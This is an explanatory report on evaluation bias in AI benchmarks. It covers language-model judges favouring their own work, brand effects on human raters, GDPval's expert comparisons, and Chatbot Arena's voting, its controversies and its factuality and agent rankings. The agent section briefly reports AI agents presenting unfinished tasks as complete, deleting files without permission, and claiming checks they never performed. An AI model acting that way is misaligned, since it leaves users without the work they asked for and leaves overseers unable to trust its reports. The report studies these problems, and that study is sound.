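Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this difference arose because some models made selections that nearly every judge liked, not because of bias. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues still found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges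 but let the size of the effect differ between them.

The labelled test matched each judge's own selections with others that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection alone, once labelled as its own and once as another model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The selection's actual source had no detectable effect.

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "own" than when it was labelled "other". Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "other".

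The effect was smaller on full-length research proposals, which the researchers had another model rewrite in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

These were all absolute scores of one item at a time, the format Saraf and colleagues thought safer. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, which would be enough to decide many close comparisons.

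Researchers can also keep the work the same and change what the judge is told about its own identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, using the fact that some models have no reliable information about which model they are when accessed through an API. In one task, GPT-4o had to pair each word in a list of good and bad words with GPT or Gemini. With no stated identity, it gave GPT the good words and Gemini the bad ones 53% of the time, close to chance. The rate rose to 94% when its instructions began by calling it ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when they called it Gemini.

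Gemini 2.0 Flash followed its stated identity less completely. Its preference for the name Gemini over GPT fell from 99% to 56% when the instructions called it ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, which had no reputation.

Matching words to names is very different from judging answers, so Lehr and colleagues also collected ratings of job candidates who had praised one of the models and of products that ran on one of them. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale.

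| What GPT-4o was told it was | Chatbot that ran on GPT | Chatbot that ran on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In 20 of 24 such tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their stated identity. The gaps were often less than a quarter of a point, but the ratings varied so little that the matching option would come out ahead 66% of the time if one rating for each option were drawn at random. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed these results.

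### When judges see the real names

These experiments show that a judge can respond to being told that work is its own. They do not show that real names increase self-preference in an ordinary evaluation, where a judge also sees its competitors' names and may respond to the style of the answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question.

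Judges favored their own answers even with names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. When the researchers showed the true names for 200 of the questions, self-preference on those questions fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

This is not evidence against brand bias, because the measure cancels out any bias that all judges share. If every judge ranked Claude's answers one place higher on seeing the name, Claude's ranking of its own answers would rise by the same amount as the other judges' rankings of them, and the difference would stay the same. The general preference for the name Claude that Saraf and colleagues found could therefore be present without changing this figure.

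Self-preference persisted without names, which seems to conflict with the null result from Chae and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the medical judges read free text, in which each model's style was visible. Even with names hidden, a judge may recognise its own style or rank highly the same features that it puts into its own answers.

Ansari and colleagues also collected scores, which sometimes conflicted with the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge that scores every answer low but still ranks its own near the top would produce this pattern, so raw scores can hide a self-preference that shows up in rankings.

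A high win rate for a judge's own answers is not a reliable sign of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of its competitors' answers, but the panel as a whole also put those answers first by a wide margin. Its self-preference was a little under one place. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

Other tests of real names have given mixed results:

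- Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, replaced neutral aliases with real names in pairwise comparisons. Self-preference rose on average among smaller models and fell sharply among the largest ones, perhaps because position bias increased at the same time.
- In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o showed little bias towards its own answers when names were hidden. It gave itself more wins when it saw them, a change of 13 percentage points.
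- In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers rotated the names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among cybersecurity plans. Putting a judge's own name on a plan changed its score by about zero on average.

Showing a model's true name can raise a judge's rating if the name is the judge's own and lower it if the name has a poor reputation, and both effects can apply to the same name. Gemini's treatment of its own name in the blog-post study fits this, though nobody has measured the two effects separately in the same judge. Whether showing names raises or lowers ratings overall may depend on which models are in the test.

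### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

Model names became a public concern in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and withdrew older models from ChatGPT, and many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option a day later, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The complaints could have been about GPT-5's answers or about losing a familiar product.

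An anonymous developer set up a website where people could compare the two models without seeing their names. Visitors saw two answers to the same prompt, picked one, and repeated this for 5, 10 or 20 rounds before learning which model they had favoured. The developer used a version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering, and told both models to give short, unformatted answers because formatting would have made the models too easy to tell apart.

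A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence about users in general, because people chose whether to take the test and then whether to post. Someone who had complained about GPT-5 and then picked it in most rounds might have been more or less willing to share the result.

Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings for AI developers, ran a more careful test with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own personal prompts, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice, and saw the answers as "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties.

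Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but the result is about one and a half standard errors from an even split, so chance could easily explain it. The answers' individual ratings were also nearly equal. Evaluators rated each answer with both in view, so these ratings do not show what people would have thought of either answer alone.

The evaluators marked GPT-4o as sycophantic (too eager to flatter or agree) in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and GPT-5 better at asking follow-up questions, so users who missed GPT-4o's warmth were probably responding to a real difference between the models.

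Neither test can show how much of the backlash was due to the name, because neither had a second group judge the same answers with the names visible. A nearly even split among strangers is also compatible with strong, sincere complaints from a minority who had used GPT-4o for months. Many of those people objected to losing the choice of model, which a vote between two answers does not measure.

The tests may not have been fully blind either. Surge AI left the models' styles intact, including GPT-4o's emojis and GPT-5's habit of ending with an offer of further help. Anyone who had followed the controversy might have guessed which model wrote each answer. The website's plain, short answers made guessing harder but also removed some of the differences that users had complained about.

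### Do model names sway human raters?

Researchers often assume that model names influence judges. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate answers from four models and hid the models' names on the grounds that brand effects in AI are "potent", but the experiment did not test this. Karim also reports a "brand premium" for ChatGPT, since people who chose its answers were willing to pay more when they found the answers more attractive. These people never saw the name, so the premium cannot have come from the brand.

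In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students chose two models from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and compared the models' answers with the names visible. The researchers chose this design to include the effect of brand familiarity, but without a group that saw no names, that effect can't be separated from the quality of the answers.

*SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5*, an analysis by Scale AI, compares votes that people cast during their own conversations with AI models to votes on prompts written specifically to test the models. It does not compare people who knew the models' names with people who did not. The reasoning version of GPT-5 ranked surprisingly low on the Showdown leaderboard, which is based on votes from people's own conversations. When Scale AI asked annotators to write test prompts instead, GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with 11 of 12 opponents.

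*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest randomised experiment. Before using a GPT or Claude model, 162 participants read a page giving a model's name and capability scores. For a third of them, the page was accurate. The others read about a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone might use GPT-3.5 labelled as GPT-5.

Before using the model, people who had read a description of a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who had read a description of a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed but did not close after they worked with the model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. If anything, the gap understates the effect of the description, because the people who expected more had, on average, worse models. The quality of the finished work depended on the model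 they actually used, not on the description.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including those behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model, but this goes beyond their evidence. Their participants rated a model after a whole session instead of rating individual answers, and each person had seen different answers. Every group was shown a model name, whereas some well-known leaderboards hide names until people have voted.

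A label can also change what people think of a model without changing how they respond to its arguments. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their...*, had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o under one of two invented names, "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Before the debate, people trusted the good intentions of the supposedly Chinese model less, though not its competence. GPT-4o changed their minds just as much under either name. But someone can be persuaded by an answer and still give it a low rating, and invented names lack the reputation of a real product.

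Apparently, no randomised experiment has compared people's judgements of the same AI answers with and without model names. Brand bias in human raters is therefore inferred from these experiments and from the effects of human and AI authorship labels. The inference is reasonable, but the size of the bias is unknown and can't be estimated from the 50-point shift found in three model judges.

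## GDPval: professionals compare human and machine work without names

GDPval is a test in which professionals compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts. OpenAI released it in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product, because its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and ends in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck.

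For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation (14 on average) to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work called the deliverable. One task, shown on the conference poster, is to write a procedure for handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii, as a branded PDF with screenshots. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the results below come from 220 that OpenAI published.

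The person who wrote each task also supplied the human deliverable, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Each model produced three deliverables for the same request. Other professionals from the same occupation then saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. The rankings show whether the model's work was better than, as good as or worse than the human's. Three graders judged each deliverable, so every model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it.

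GDPval's comparisons may favour the human work. If a lawyer writes a request to fit an existing brief, the brief will contain what the request asks for. The human deliverable is also one person's work, and GDPval does not measure how often a second lawyer's work would beat it.

### How far the graders agreed

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time on this measure.

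Graders could reach much of that agreement without sharing any view of the particular deliverables. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually pick the human. The same calculation gives 59% for o4-mini, 54% for o3 and 52% for GPT-5, an average of 61% for the four OpenAI models. The 71% also covers models from other companies, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the graders' agreement about individual pieces of work was probably modest. Averaging 1,980 comparisons removes most of the noise from their disagreements, but not any bias they share.

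OpenAI also built an automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that predicts which deliverable experts would prefer. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it the request, the reference files, both deliverables and an expert-written marking guide. The grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, and less often on deliverables from strong OpenAI models, which may reflect self-preference. OpenAI recommends human graders where possible.

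### Wins, ties and the 50% line

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in 2025. Graders rated its work as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper called this "just over half", which a later version corrected to "just under half".

That headline figure counts a tie as a full success for the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) also gives the share of clear wins, from which the shares of ties and losses can be calculated.

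| Model | Better than the human's | Tie | Worse | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

The headline score rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with 17.8 points coming from more ties and 14.3 from more wins. The models' work may have become harder to separate from the experts', or graders may have become more willing to call a tie. OpenAI does not explain the change.

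Ties also raise the score at which a model equals the experts. A model that won and lost equally often would score 50% plus half its tie rate, but the conference poster draws the line at 50%. At GPT-5.2 Thinking's tie rate, the score for equality is 60.6%. The model is 10 points above that, compared with 21 points above the poster's line. OpenAI also reports a "no ties" score of 61.0% for the model without saying how it was calculated. Counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same figure, 60.4%.

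Scores kept rising in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of comparisons. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI attributed the GPT-5.2 scores to expert human judges but did not say who graded GPT-5.5. It also gave only the combined figure for wins and ties.

OpenAI left GDPval out of the benchmark tables for *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own adaptation of GDPval and placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rescaled form of Bradley–Terry strength, and a 45-point gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol.

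### Accuracy and presentation

The graders' written explanations give some idea of what decided the 2025 comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the explanations by type of failure. The shares of all samples below are sums of their subcategories.

| Reason the model's work lost | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
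| Missing content or wrong type of file | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Factual errors were the least common reason graders gave for every model. But the table counts only errors that graders noticed and cited, so an invented figure in a spreadsheet would not be counted if nobody checked it.

The table also omits most losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and the listed reasons cover 18 of those 61 percentage points. Claude lost 52%, and the reasons cover 15 points. The remaining losses may include many in which the grader found the human's work better overall, and a style advantage would be hardest to detect in those cases.

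Even the sorting of the models' strengths and weaknesses is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. In the later version they praised its instruction following instead, although in their table it missed instructions more often than Claude.

Presentation mattered to some extent. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect the layout before submitting them. This removed stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. In the same prompt, they also asked GPT-5 to check its work against the instructions, so better presentation may not explain the whole gain.

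Win rates also varied with file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's rate as 14% for plain text, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files. GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%. Graders may have preferred Claude's good layout in PDFs and PowerPoint files, but plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

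Some of this is legitimate judgment rather than bias, because a client who orders slides wants legible slides, and a PDF covered in black squares is a worse PDF. Layout becomes a problem when it hides or makes up for weak content. Unlike some leaderboards, GDPval does not correct its win rates for layout.

### Could graders recognise the machine?

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but did not change the files' contents. They acknowledge that graders may have recognised some of the work anyway. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. GPT-5's black squares were probably another clue, at least for graders who had seen them before.

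Some of these clues would have been easy to remove. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* deleted phrases such as "I am an online chatbot" from medical replies before anyone rated them. Habits of style or layout are harder to remove because doing so changes the work that graders are supposed to judge.

Experts can be very good at spotting machine work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience recognised 69, 70 and 70 of 70 chatbot replies as AI-written. Length alone was a strong clue, since the chatbot's replies had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. However, the recognition counts cover only the chatbot's replies, so an evaluator who called every reply AI-written would also score 100%.

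Unlike Aharoni and colleagues, Patwardhan and colleagues do not report asking graders to guess the source, and no outside critic appears to have tested the blinding. If GDPval's graders could identify the source nearly as accurately as Aharoni's participants, the models may have won less often because of the usual bias against AI authorship, though professionals might react differently from ordinary readers.

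### Better than a human's, but good enough?

A win rate ranks two pieces of work but doesn't measure whether either is usable. A piece can win when both contain a serious error, or lose when both are excellent. A loss because of a dull chart also counts the same as a loss because of a dangerous diagnosis.

Patwardhan and colleagues addressed part of this by asking other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts called about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% bad and unfit for use. In about 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work to the human's. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

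GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, but if the sample was representative, only about 18% of all its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use, including just under 2% that were catastrophic. Nobody gave such ratings to the human work or to the GPT-5 deliverables that won or tied, some of which may also have been unusable. The rating options referred to "the model completion" and "the human completion", so the second group of experts apparently knew which was which.

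The difference between losing and being unusable has a large effect on how much time a model might save. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the model's work is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + chance of redoing the task × human's time

GDPval treats every model loss as a task the expert must redo. For GPT-5, that gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone, so using the model makes the expert about 1.12 times as fast. If the expert redoes only the 18% of outputs that are unfit for use, the total falls to 186 minutes and the expert is about 2.2 times as fast.

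The second estimate assumes that winning work is usable and that the reviewer catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. If just under 2% of tasks failed catastrophically, the reviewer missed all of those failures, and each took about 200 hours to fix, the saving of 218 minutes per task would disappear. The harm from a wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent recommendation could easily be greater than that.

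OpenAI gave no severity ratings when it announced the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Fewer losses probably mean fewer bad failures, but the remaining losses could be more or less serious on average than GPT-5's.

In an earlier medical study from 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had clinicians compare physicians' and a chatbot's replies to patients' questions from a public online forum, without telling them who wrote which. The clinicians chose the better reply and rated both for quality and empathy, and the chatbot did better on all three measures. The quality ratings indicate how good each reply was, which a preference alone does not, although the clinicians gave them with both replies in view. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports similar ratings from online participants, who also found replies more empathic when they believed a physician had written them.

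Physicians' forum posts may be easy to beat, however. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors judged replies to health questions on Reddit against ten standards. For replies tagged as a physician's, at least 45% of ratings were negative on nine of the ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies met nine of the standards in more than 90% of ratings, so they were good by this measure as well as better than the physicians'. A much worse chatbot could also have beaten those physicians, and a win rate alone would not have shown the difference between the two chatbots.

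## Chatbot Arena: anonymous votes by the public

GDPval's graders were experienced professionals who spent almost two hours on a task. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

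### From a prompt to a ranking

Visitors write their own prompts. The site sends each prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one of the answers, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it would be hard to get so many different people to score answers by the same standard. Arena's *How It Works* describes essentially the same steps today.

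Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that mention a model or its developer, since these could reveal which model wrote an answer. They also tested a filter that flags suspicious voters by comparing a person's votes with other people's votes on the same models. The test included 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. In one setting, the filter caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings also leave out votes that people cast after seeing the models' names, including all votes in "Side by Side" mode, where users choose which two models to compare.

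The site converts the votes into Elo-style scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the calculation gives extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. Each score has a margin of error. In the 2024 method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own, so models that are too close to separate can share a rank. The leaderboard now also shows a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the margins allow.

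The leading models have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, put Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1507 points from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 points from 72,099 votes, and every model in the top ten had at least 1492. The first model therefore led the tenth by at most 15 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 52% of the time.

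### Harsher verdicts, steady choices

Voters don't see the models' names before they cast an anonymous vote, so Arena's ranking should be largely free of brand bias. Comparing these votes with those from Side by Side mode, where the names are visible, wouldn't isolate the effect of that bias. People choose the models themselves in Side by Side mode, so the models and prompts would differ as well as the labelling.

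Anonymous votes can show how people's standards change, because voters don't know whether they are judging an old model or a new one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the combined share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model just as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning.

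"Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, since it means neither answer meets the voter's standard. The result therefore fits the simple model of a judgment, in which a rater's leniency affects scores but cancels out of comparisons.

The change came both from individual voters, who became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and from later arrivals, who were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also had no access to the prompts and relied on labels for features such as complexity, so part of the rise could be due to people learning to ask harder questions in ways the labels missed.

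A stable ranking can still be wrong if voters' bias towards confident answers stays the same from month to month.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Hiding a model's name doesn't stop its developer from training it to win votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an "experimental" version, which ranked second. That version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download wrote much more plainly and placed around 32nd when the site tested it.

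LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 battle results and promised to change its rules.

The two versions were variants of the same model, so the gap of about 30 places probably came more from differences in writing style than in knowledge. Voters may still have had good reason to prefer the experimental version for the questions they asked. The more obvious problem was that Meta had advertised a score earned by a different version from the one it released.

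The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address that problem. To get a published score for a model available on Arena before its public release, a developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and must release it within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. But a developer can still train a model to please voters, as long as it releases that same model.

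### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can also test several unreleased models on Arena under codenames before choosing which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta variants on the site in a single month before Llama 4's release. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the rankings of the few companies that do this most.

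Part of the inflation is luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Ignoring ties, each score would have a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of the 27 scores would on average be two standard errors, or about 22 points, too high. With 3,000 votes each, it would be about 13 points too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The same rough calculation gives 14, so the estimate is plausible. LMArena correctly pointed out that the effect disappears as new votes arrive, but it also called the effect minimal, and 11 points is not minimal on a leaderboard where the top ten models can be within 15 points of each other.

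New votes remove only the part of a variant's lead that came from luck. A variant that voters do prefer will keep its lead, whether they prefer it because it is more useful or because it uses more emojis. LMArena regards this as a benefit of testing, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The benefit depends on whether the variant voters like best is also the best model.

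The two sides also disagreed about several other points:

- **Who could test.** Singh and colleagues described an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit models if there was capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the company where several of the researchers worked. Singh and colleagues had themselves disclosed that some of them had submitted models to the site.
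- **Who got the data.** Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. But the smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. In the paper, these received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree.
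- **What the data is worth.** When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change.

The last reply is fair but incomplete. ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, so the experiment still suggests that access to the site's data is an advantage.

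Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Arena has accepted neither proposal. Developers may still test several variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a model before it has enough votes. But if a model was tested before its release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, and developers can't stop testing of a model that is already public.

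*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that models can be recognised from their answers, so a vote may not be fully blind even when the models' names are hidden.

### A business built on votes

Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users.

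Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Its annualized revenue reached $100 million by June, though The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay by usage and have not committed to recurring payments. In October, Arena announced another $200 million of funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

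Some of Arena's customers make the models it ranks. This gives Arena a reason to please them, but also a reason to keep its rankings credible, since its business depends on that credibility. The complaints by Singh and colleagues predate the paid service and are not evidence that customers can buy a better score.

### Quality or appeal?

Unlike most raters, Arena's voters wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted and can tell whether an answer provides it. Their questions also change all the time, so a developer can't prepare by memorising a fixed test. Some of what critics call appeal is part of quality, because a clear, pleasant answer is better than a muddled one with the same facts.

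To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. They asked graduate students to judge the same answers without seeing the models' names, and to look up the facts.

| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, Arena users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, two experts | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |
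| Users' agreement with each expert | 72.8% and 77.8% | 73.8% and 83.1% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 75% and 73% | 67% and 71% |

Chiang and colleagues take the agreement rates as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. But, as with GDPval's graders, chance could produce most of this agreement, because everyone usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. The bottom row leaves out ties, and counting them would probably lower its figures. The test is better evidence that users and experts agree on the stronger model than that they agree on particular answers.

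The weaker models' win rates were also 6 to 13 percentage points higher with users than with experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Careless voting would pull win rates towards 50% even if style had no effect, so style may account for only part of the gap.

In July 2026, Arena began to offer a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, reasoning that voters may miss errors because checking claims by hand is slow. Arena picks battles at random, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins a second, factual contest. Arena then fits one score per model to both the votes and the factual results, giving the factual results a weight of 25% by default. Users have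 to switch this ranking on, and the standard one still uses votes alone.

About 87% of the claims in ordinary chat answers were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

Scores for preference and factual accuracy were only weakly correlated, so a high rank in the votes is a poor guide to how often a model's claims are true. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy received more weight. This drop is not evidence that voters reward falsehood, because the top models on one measure will usually do less well on any other measure that is only weakly related to it.

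The factual measure also has problems. Because it uses averages, an answer with one true claim beats an answer with 19 true claims and one false one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. Leaving the whole judgment to AI models is not clearly better, since Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers.

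The votes are good evidence about what users can judge for themselves, such as whether an answer addresses their question and is easy to follow. They are much weaker evidence about whether an answer is accurate when users would have to look up the facts.

### Agents and claims of finished work

Users have even more to check when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In one week in 2026, the average session in Arena's Agent Mode involved about 16 tool uses, and some sessions produced whole websites or financial models. Comparing two such projects properly could take hundreds of times longer than reading two chat answers, and many of the steps are hard to see in the finished product.

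The agent ranking that Arena launched in June 2026 therefore doesn't use pairwise votes. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records how the session goes. The first version used five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed mistakes when the user pointed them out
- how quickly it recovered from its own command-line errors
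- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

By November, Arena's Agent Arena Index combined four measures, including task completion.

The first measure is an absolute judgment of one piece of work, so a user's leniency doesn't cancel out as it does in a comparison. But random assignment makes generous and strict users equally likely to get each model, so their differences average out over thousands of sessions. The last two measures don't depend on the user's opinion.

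A user can still approve work that only looks finished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task undone but present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Like a confident wrong answer, bluffing can deceive someone who judges one piece of work at a time as easily as someone who compares two.

In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which measures how well agents follow users' intentions. It covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations of models generally did better. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never performed.

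## AlpacaEval and Arena: correcting votes for length and layout

Collecting the thousands of votes Arena needs to rank a model is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test every new version. AlpacaEval is a cheaper substitute that replaces the voters with a language model. It uses 805 fixed prompts that resemble what people asked Alpaca, an early chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. A judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

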